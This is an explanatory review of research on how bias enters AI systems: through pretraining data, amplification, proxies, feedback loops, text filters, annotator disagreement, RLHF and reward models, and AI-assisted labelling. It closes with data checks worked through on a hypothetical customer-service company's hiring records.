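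Large language models learn from text, which contains stereotypes as well as facts. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed this process by testing copies of models that developers had saved during training. They tested each copy on pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 percent means no overall preference.

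In a small version of OLMo 2, an open model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. It then stayed roughly level, even through the later stages when developers adjust the model's behaviour. The model also preferred a stereotype more strongly when the words involved appeared together more often in its training text. This link developed within the first few thousand steps of training.

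In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender imbalance from an entire pretraining dataset to a model's output and found it larger in the output. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found a correlation between gender associations in a large image dataset and those in models trained on it. These studies make it likely that the data are the source of the bias, but they don't show what a model would have learned from different data.

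### Models that exaggerate a pattern

Some models enlarge imbalances in their training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training photographs of cooking, but the model identified a man as the cook in only 16 percent of new ones. Across all activities, the majority sex's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training data, and 7 points higher for activities in which that sex made up at least 70 percent. Only 46 percent of the activities showed an increase. In a second collection of photographs, the average increase was 3.6 points.

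This happens because a model that is unsure does best by guessing the more common answer. If women are the cooks in two thirds of the photographs and a new one is too blurred to show who is cooking, "woman" is the best guess. A model that follows this rule will answer "woman" for every blurred photograph. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that even the best possible classifier can give nearly everyone the same label when the features barely separate the classes, however slight the original imbalance.

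If models exaggerate bias because they are uncertain, more training data should reduce the exaggeration. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) tested this by training an image classifier on between 10 and 100 percent of a dataset. Beyond a certain size, more data reduced the exaggeration. It was also lower with very small training sets, because the model had not learned the pattern well enough to exaggerate it.

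Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the model's predictions to keep the sex ratio for each activity close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average exaggeration by 40 percent in one collection and 47 percent in the other, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose to 20 percent. Because the method aims to match the training data, it could at best have raised that share to 33 percent.

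Image generators can also exaggerate imbalances in their training data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes generators trained on handwritten sixes and nines in fixed proportions. The smallest network roughly reproduced the proportions and deeper ones exaggerated them, so the design of the network matters as well as the data. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a commercial generator called Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance of occupations by 44 percent compared with US labour statistics, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan, reduced it. Without the training data, it's impossible to tell whether Gen-4 exaggerated its data or learned from pictures that were already more skewed than the job market.

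### Why deleting the protected attribute often fails

Suppose the customer-service company removes sex from its records, which cover 500 men and 500 women. Managers rated 60 percent of the men "good" and 50 percent of the women. Suppose also that 40 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men have had a career break, and that these breaks don't affect how well anyone works.

Of the 220 people with a break, 200 are women, and managers rated 112 of the 220 "good", or 51 percent. They rated 438 of the 780 people without a break "good", or 56 percent. A model given only the break as input will score people with one about five points lower. Women's average score will be two points below men's, and men who took a break will also get the lower score. Each additional feature that differs between the sexes lets the model reproduce more of the original ten-point gap.

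Information about a patient's sex can't be removed from an image by deleting a column. *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography* (2024) reports that when a program grouped X-rays by visual features, without any demographic data, some of the groups still differed greatly in their share of men and women. For *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, researchers trained models to detect a disease from photoacoustic scans, which combine light and sound. In one training set the disease was equally common in both sexes. In others it was two or five times as common in men, or occurred only in men. They conclude that the models used sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but the test pool of 40 allows only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

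Deleting an attribute can also do harm. In the blood-reading example, a model that isn't given the patient's sex has to use one cutoff for everyone, so it misses women whom a model with two cutoffs would diagnose. Whether deletion helps depends on whether the attribute's link to the label reflects prejudice or a real difference between the groups.

### When decisions determine the next data

A company sees only the work of the people it hires. If its hiring tool wrongly rejects women, those women never produce the records that could be used to correct it.

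Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but police records happen to show 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the software sends a patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one incident wherever it goes. After 100 days the records show 111 incidents in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, and they appear to confirm the software's forecasts.

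Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved in a mathematical model that predictive policing software can create a runaway feedback loop, and reproduced the loop in simulations. The software kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates were. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but could not remove it. Changing the software's inputs removed the loop and let the software learn the true rates. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts related work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who showed that the program PredPol marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. A simulation can show that a loop is possible, but the loop's strength in a real city depends on how much of the data comes from patrols and how closely officers follow the forecasts.

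A version of this problem now affects language models, because the web text they learn from increasingly includes text that other models wrote. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those and repeated the process five times. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

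The gap in the table summarises how much the model's true positive rate differs between men and women when it identifies people's professions. The other score comes from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four choices per question, on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
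| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the MMLU score hardly changed. By the fourth round of continued biographies, the model had also lost eight points on MMLU. In the other version, the gap returned almost to its starting size, but only because the model was getting worse overall. Its MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing, and it identified fewer professions correctly. The researchers also cite the model's improving ability to predict its training text, but the model had written a growing share of that text, which made it easier to predict.

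The gap still widened when each round started from a fresh copy of the model, so the synthetic text itself has an effect. The experiment used one small model and added no new human text apart from the openings and examples. In earlier work that the paper cites, keeping enough human text prevented or weakened the general decline, so the results probably overstate the risk for developers who mix human and synthetic text.

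### What text filters remove

Before pretraining, developers filter web text to remove spam, pornography and abuse. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection whose creators had discarded every page containing a word from a blocklist. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a classifier and found that the blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those classed as White-aligned. Less than a third of the removed pages were on largely sexual topics, and others concerned medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

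Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, confirmed the direction of this finding but cast doubt on its size. Of the 16 newer filters they tested, most of which use a model instead of a word list, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. They also asked three native speakers to check pages from C4 that the same dialect classifier had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the pages that the classifier gave a 50 to 60 percent probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42 percent therefore includes pages that aren't in the dialect at all.

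Filters also remove text about some groups at higher rates. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual vocabulary, also used for C4, accounted for 77 percent of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the other direction. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the filtered text they read, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) likewise found that filters that reduce harmful text also leave vulnerable groups less represented.

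These studies examined the text but not how filtering it affects a finished model. Dodge and colleagues write that models trained on such filtered text will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not test this by training models with and without the blocklist. Yahia and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing models from 25 pretraining recipes that differed only in their data. Keeping only the top 10 percent of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points with one text collection and lowered it by 1.9 with another. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to 50 percent on two tests but moved race scores in opposite directions.

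Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point, the overall score varied by 3.9 points and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by 19 points. They measured stereotypes but not how well a model understands African American English, which removing dialect text would probably damage most.

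### Whether adding or rebalancing data helps

Balancing the data worked for Larrazabal and colleagues' X-rays, and adding data chosen to address a particular weakness can work too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a targeted change to a chest X-ray dataset narrowed the gap in false positive rates by 69 percent between white patients and Black patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The gap in true positive rates narrowed by only 14 percent, so how successful such a change looks depends a good deal on the measure.

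*Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports that training on equal numbers of men and women had opposite effects on accuracy in two heart datasets. For coronary artery disease, it raised accuracy from 86 to 88 percent and cut the share of sick women the model missed from 25 to 5 percent. For heart failure, it lowered accuracy from 84 to 76 percent, with the largest drop among men. A possible explanation given in the study is that the signs of disease conflict between the sexes. The same conflict arises in the blood-reading example, where a compromise cutoff of 45 makes five times as many errors as a cutoff of 50.

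Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when balancing will help. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and retrained the last layer on 11 mixtures in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A chest X-ray model worked equally well on older patients whether or not there were any in the retraining data. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when that source was missing from the retraining data.

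Three common explanations failed to account for the difference: how rare the group had been in the original data, how poorly the model had performed on it, and how uneven its labels were. A better predictor was how differently the model internally represents patients from the two groups who have the same diagnosis. If it represents them alike, it can learn what it needs for one group from examples of the other. In two large radiology models, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across groups by about three points.

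This is compatible with the findings of Larrazabal and colleagues, who retrained the whole network and sometimes left out one sex's X-rays entirely. Alloula and colleagues' starting models had usually been trained on both groups, and when they trained models from scratch, some effects were up to ten times larger. A company that adapts an existing model may therefore gain little from balancing the sexes in its own data, while the developer of the original model could gain much more. Balancing the data would not correct unfair labels like those from the customer-service managers.

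## Studies of human labels and ratings

People have to decide what the right answers are before a model can learn them. Sometimes developers reuse past decisions, such as the managers' ratings at the customer-service company or a lender's approvals. Other times, they pay annotators to read posts, examine scans or compare a chatbot's answers.

Researchers can study human judgements directly by giving the same item to different people, or giving different people different instructions, and comparing their labels. Some then train a model on the labels to see how much of the difference it learns.

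Paid annotators usually work from written guidelines. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which set out one interpretation for everyone to apply, from descriptive ones, which ask annotators for their own view. A single correct label makes sense only under prescriptive guidelines. Guidelines can also introduce bias. If a rule tells annotators to mark every post with a swear word as abusive, careful annotators will agree almost perfectly, but they will all mislabel friendly swearing as abuse.

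### Testing a model against biased labels

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 40 in each group are qualified. Labellers recognise all 40 in group A but only 30 in group B, and never mark an unqualified person as qualified. A model learns to copy the labels exactly, and its developer tests it on applicants whom the same people labelled.

| | Group A | Group B |
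|---|---|---|
| Really qualified | 40 | 40 |
| Labelled qualified, and selected by the model | 40 | 30 |
| True positive rate in the test | 40 of 40, or 100% | 30 of 30, or 100% |
| Real true positive rate | 40 of 40, or 100% | 30 of 40, or 75% |

The model rejects a quarter of group B's qualified applicants. The test cannot detect this because those ten people look the same in the records as the 60 who are unqualified, so the model appears to be perfect and to treat both groups alike.

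The test would also penalise a better model. One that selected all 40 qualified people in group B would appear to make ten mistakes, giving it a false positive rate of 14 percent and a positive predictive value of 75 percent for that group. A developer choosing between the two models by this test would pick the one that repeats the labellers' errors.

Comparing selection rates does show a difference, because it doesn't use the labels. The model selects 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. But the figures would be the same if group B really had only 30 qualified applicants. Distinguishing these situations requires information beyond the labels, such as a work test, a second panel that doesn't know who belongs to which group, or the later performance of some applicants whom the labellers rejected. The same difficulty arises when every label is accurate but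 records the wrong thing, as when a hospital predicts patients' costs instead of how ill they are.

Labelling errors distort a fairness test less when they affect both groups equally. If the labellers had also missed ten qualified people in group A, the test would still overstate the model's true positive rate, but it would correctly show no gap between the groups.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

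The best-known evidence of label errors that differ by group comes from research on detecting abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely annotators were to have marked it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

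The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The table gives the classifiers' false positive rates.

| Classifier's label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first collection) | 46% | 9% |
| Abusive (second collection) | 26% | 4.5% |

In the first collection, the classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94 percent against 87.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the high false positive rate. The error rates are also measured against the annotators' own labels, so if annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the real false positive rate is probably higher than 46 percent.

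A correlation can't show that the labels were wrong, because the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets. One set of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33 percent among those who knew the dialect and 30 percent among those told to consider race. So the labels depended partly on what the annotators knew about the author. The experiment doesn't establish which ratings were right, though. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

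*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found little evidence that hiring more Black annotators would remedy the bias. The researchers asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and 173 people to rate 571 posts, and used questionnaires to measure the raters' beliefs. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to.

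Raters' beliefs mattered more. In the larger group of raters, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The correlations were much weaker (below 0.1) for posts in African American English, but in the second study conservative raters found such posts more offensive and more racist. The first study had only about 80 Black participants, so it could have missed a small difference by race.

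Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

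### Who the annotators are, and whether it matters

Users of a dataset often cannot find out who labelled it. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, 78 hate speech datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, report nothing about their annotators' backgrounds. Age and gender are reported most often, each in 33 datasets. Only three datasets report political leanings, although annotators' beliefs predicted ratings better than race did in *Annotators with Attitudes*.

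Researchers disagree about whether such details would help. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged a chatbot's answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. When the researchers adjusted language models using one group's ratings at a time, the resulting models differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness.

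But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they compared, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other researchers have tried to predict individual ratings from people's backgrounds, with poor results. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given text. Some versions received only the text, some also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and some received the text with an identification number for the rater.

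Demographic details slightly improved predictions for raters whose other ratings were in the training data, but the rater's identification number improved them much more. For new raters, demographic details made almost no difference. The researchers found that the small gain for known raters came mostly from people with an unusual combination of attributes. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn how she rates without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

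In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect on its own. One of the two was POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) had found a notable effect of age and occupation in the same ratings.

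Differences in statistical method may explain the conflict. In POPQUORN, 262 people supplied 13,036 ratings. If a few of the older raters happen to be strict, an analysis that treats every rating as independent will wrongly attribute their strictness to age. Maurer and colleagues avoided this error by allowing each rater a personal level of strictness. Their method also pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may miss real but modest ones.

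The researchers did find effects that depend on both the rater and the text. Older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. In another dataset, women appeared to rate comments more harshly when they contained slurs related to prostitution. An average over all comments would hide these differences, because most comments contain no such words. The researchers suggest collecting more ratings from women of different backgrounds for comments with such slurs.

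Raters' backgrounds also matter more in some tasks than in others. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that attributes such as gender, race and politics affect ratings mainly in socially charged tasks, and do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people of different nationalities, ages and genders gave similar answers about how a model should behave.

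Part of the dispute arises because one side asks whether demographics predict an individual's labels, while the other asks whether they shift a group's average. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a finding that demographic attributes explain only about 8 percent of the variation in labels for sexism, which is far too little to predict how one person will label an item. But if all of that 8 percent came from a single division into two groups of equal size, the groups' average ratings would differ by more than half a standard deviation. A developer who recruited from only one group would then shift the labels across the whole dataset, and collecting more labels from that group would not correct the shift.

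### Majority votes and disagreement

Most datasets reduce several ratings of an item to one label. *Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 hate speech datasets that use a simple majority vote and 27 that bring in more annotators. Nine discard items on which annotators disagree.

A majority vote can almost erase a minority's view. Suppose that a fifth of the available raters belong to a religious minority, that all of them recognise a certain remark as an insult, and that nobody else does. If five randomly chosen raters judge each post containing the remark, at least three will come from the minority only about 6 percent of the time, so the majority vote will label about 94 percent of these posts harmless. More raters would make this worse. With 25 per post, fewer than one post in a thousand would be labelled insulting.

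The case for voting is that much disagreement is error. Annotators get tired, misread posts and misunderstand instructions, and where an item has one right answer, a vote among several people usually removes such mistakes. Some apparent disagreement comes from items left blank. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and these blanks caused much of that person's apparent disagreement with others. Dropping such annotators raises the measured agreement, but the new figure applies only to the items and people that remain.

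Other researchers treat disagreement among raters as information. If women consistently judge some comments more harshly than men do, a single label hides this difference in how the comments affect people. Ali and colleagues tested the effect of discarding disagreement by adjusting language models on the same set of ratings, combined in different ways. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. However, each answer had about three ratings on average, so keeping them all probably also gave the models more training examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

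In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) propose using disagreement among raters by sorting ratings into groups that reflect similar values, for example by comparing raters' reasons. The model then learns a separate adjustment for each group, and training penalises it if its average prediction for a group differs from that group's actual ratings. In their tests, this produced more reliable predictions for each group than existing methods. But even accurate predictions of two groups' opposing views don't settle which view should prevail when a website has to decide whether to keep or remove a post.

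Noise and real differences of opinion usually occur in the same dataset, and separating them requires the individual ratings. A developer who keeps those ratings, with an anonymous number for each rater, can calculate a majority vote at any time, but can't recover the ratings from the vote alone.

### How ratings train a language model

Human ratings also shape chatbots, usually through a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe this process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages.

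First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. Next, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train the reward model, which is itself usually a language model altered to produce a number. If *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers the first is

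P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In the third stage, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal result has a simple form:

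new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

The third stage can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the chatbot, even if no rater is strongly prejudiced. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an answer in mainstream English or in African American English, and 55 percent of raters prefer the mainstream version. The reward model learns a difference in scores of about 0.2. If β is 1, the chatbot will give the mainstream version 55 percent of the time, matching the raters. If β is 10, it will do so 88 percent of the time.

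Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could also bias the ratings. If distressing material or long hours push many raters' choices in the same direction, averaging the ratings will not remove the effect. They present this as a hypothesis and have no new data to test it. Outsiders would find it hard to test, because public datasets rarely record what raters saw earlier or how long they had been working.

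### What reward models learn besides the ratings

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software to convert the questions and answers into African American Language (also called African American English), and counted how often each model gave the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 models did worse on the converted text. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

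Some of the errors concerned safety. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the question asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when the same question was in African American Language. The models also gave higher scores to mainstream English replies even when the question was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained with these models would tend to steer its users towards mainstream English.

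The main weakness of the study is the converted text. The software applies fixed rules for grammar and spelling, and speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of similar conversions at only 3 out of 5, so some of the fall in accuracy may be due to unnatural text. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, though these had no questions or preferred answers. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The evidence is therefore fairly good that reward models judge converted text less accurately, but weak that they score the dialect lower when people write it.

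Raters may not be the cause of reward models' bias against African American Language. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the data used to train the reward models, and they note that outsiders know little about who supplied most of the ratings. A reward model also begins as a language model, so it may retain bias learned from web text before it was trained on any ratings.

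Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit biases from the pretrained models they are built on, at least in broad values. They had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love".

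To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same ratings and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Substantially reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another developer's pair still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but its developer had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

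The experiment shows that identical ratings can produce different reward models. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative panel of raters and still end up with a reward model that partly reflects its pretraining text. The experiment measured one-word answers and general values, not the treatment of protected groups, so it doesn't show that racial or gender bias persists in the same way.

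### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, which is cheaper than paying people, but a model's judgements may resemble some people's more than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' labels with those of people from ten groups, defined by gender, age and region, and measures how many members of each group are among the quarter of annotators whose labels are closest to the model's. The closest groups differ from one model to another, so switching to a newer model for labelling may change whose views the labels reflect.

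Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group is not a reliable solution. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model that had not been fine-tuned for the task predicted individual raters' ratings poorly, and that giving it a rater's demographic details did not consistently improve its predictions.

A common compromise is to have a model suggest labels and a person check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators who identified themes in conversations about health and local politics, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Annotators also tended to accept them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels.

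The researchers then used the labels to test the language models that had made the suggestions, and the models' measured performance rose. This matters for fairness, as the earlier example of job applicants shows. If a model overlooks ten qualified people in group B and reviewers accept its suggestions, the labels will contain the same ten errors, and the model will get a perfect score when its developer tests it against those labels.

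How carefully people check depends on the person and the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that had supposedly come from an AI system. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the participants only had to say whether a figure was wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

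Having to type a correction made people report fewer errors, as the researchers had predicted. These participants missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, and were slightly more accurate overall (68 percent against 66). The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they spent on the task. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but the researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half the participants.

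The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. The task had objective answers and no connection with protected groups. Still, recognising that a label is unfair to a group usually requires understanding what the label is supposed to mean, so unfair labels are probably more like the errors that participants usually missed. To measure how much a model's suggestions influence the labels, a developer can have some items labelled by people who never see the suggestions and compare the two sets of labels.

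## Inspecting data before a model is trained

An organisation that has kept good records of its data can look for many of these problems before it trains a model. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and Article 10 of the EU AI Act both call for checks on data. The customer-service company's records illustrate six such checks, in the order a company would probably run them. The table adds some invented details to the earlier figures.

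| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 590 | 660 |
| Left before the two-year review, so have no rating | 90 | 160 |
| Records with a rating | 500 | 500 |
| Rated "good" | 300 | 250 |
| No interview score on file | 25 | 100 |
| Had a career break | 20 | 200 |
| Over 50 years old | 28 | 12 |

The company plans to use its tool on 600 applicants. Of these, 400 are men and 200 are women, and 90 are over 50.

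### Where the records came from and whom they cover

The company starts by writing down who recorded each field, when and why, and counting the people lost at each step. The managers wrote their ratings to decide pay rises, so the ratings may reflect things that matter little when choosing whom to interview. The company also finds that 24 percent of the women and 15 percent of the men left before anyone rated them. A loss that differs this much between groups should raise concern, as should a label created for another purpose. But even a complete history of the ratings wouldn't show whether they were fair.

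Next, the company compares each group's share of the records with its share of the people the tool will judge. Women make up 50 percent of the records and 33 percent of the applicants, so they are not under-represented. People over 50 are under-represented, since they make up 4 percent of the records and 15 percent of the applicants. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure under-representation by subtracting the disadvantaged group's share from the advantaged group's. In the records, the difference is 0 for sex and 0.92 for age. Among the applicants, it is 0.70 for age. They set no universal limit for this difference and suggest choosing one based on the makeup of the target population.

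Groups that combine attributes, such as women over 50, also need to be counted. The records include only 12 of these women, and a rate of about 50 percent estimated from 12 people could easily be off by 28 percentage points in either direction. Counting doesn't involve the labels, so the women's records as a whole pass this check even though the managers misjudged one in six of the women who did the job well.

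### Missing values and label rates

The third check computes how often each field is blank for each group, and how often each group has the favourable label. Interview scores are missing for 20 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men. Engineers often delete incomplete records, which here would reduce women's share of the data from 50 to 46 percent. If they fill the blanks with the average score instead, a fifth of the women get the same score however well they did at interview.

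With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce the ten-point gap in "good" ratings less than twice in a thousand, so the company should look for a cause, which the label rates alone can't identify. Equal rates can also hide a fault. If 60 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women did the job well, but managers wrongly marked down one in seven of those women, 60 percent of each group would be rated "good".

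### Agreement between managers

Suppose a second manager independently rated 200 of the men and 200 of the women. The two managers agreed about 184 of the men (92 percent) and 168 of the women (84 percent). Some of that agreement is luck, so analysts often use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each manager rates 60 percent of the men "good", they will agree by chance 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, and kappa is 0.83. For the women, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.68. A clearly lower kappa for one group suggests that its labels are less reliable. The company could also compare male managers with female ones to see whether ratings depend on the manager's gender.

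This check misses any error that the managers share.

### Predicting sex from the other features

The company then trains a small model to predict each person's sex from the other features. It scores the model by AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man. Random guessing gives 0.5, and career breaks alone give 0.68. Suppose all the features together give 0.91, and removing career breaks lowers this only to 0.88 because home address and work history carry much of the same information. Deleting the career-break column alone would then do little to stop a model from inferring sex.

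In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, biased labels did the most harm in datasets where this AUC was above 0.9. In two datasets where it was below 0.7, even severe label bias had no statistically significant effect on the gap between groups. A high AUC is therefore a reason to examine the labels more carefully, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. The company can run this check only if it has recorded people's sex.

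### Relabelling a sample

Finally, the company picks 100 men and 100 women at random and asks an outside panel to rate their work from call transcripts. The panel does not see names or the managers' ratings. The panel and the managers each rate 60 of the men "good", but they disagree about four men, two in each direction. The panel also rates 60 of the women "good", compared with the managers' 50, and in all ten disagreements the panel's rating is higher. If the managers' errors were equally likely in either direction, all ten would be underratings about once in a thousand times.

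Relabelling is the only one of the six checks that can separate the managers' error from a real difference in performance. It is also the most expensive, and it fails if the panel makes the same mistake as the managers. For example, if both regard short calls as good work, and women's calls run longer because callers argue with them more, the panel will confirm the managers' low ratings of women. Relabelling also cannot correct for the absence of people the company never hired.

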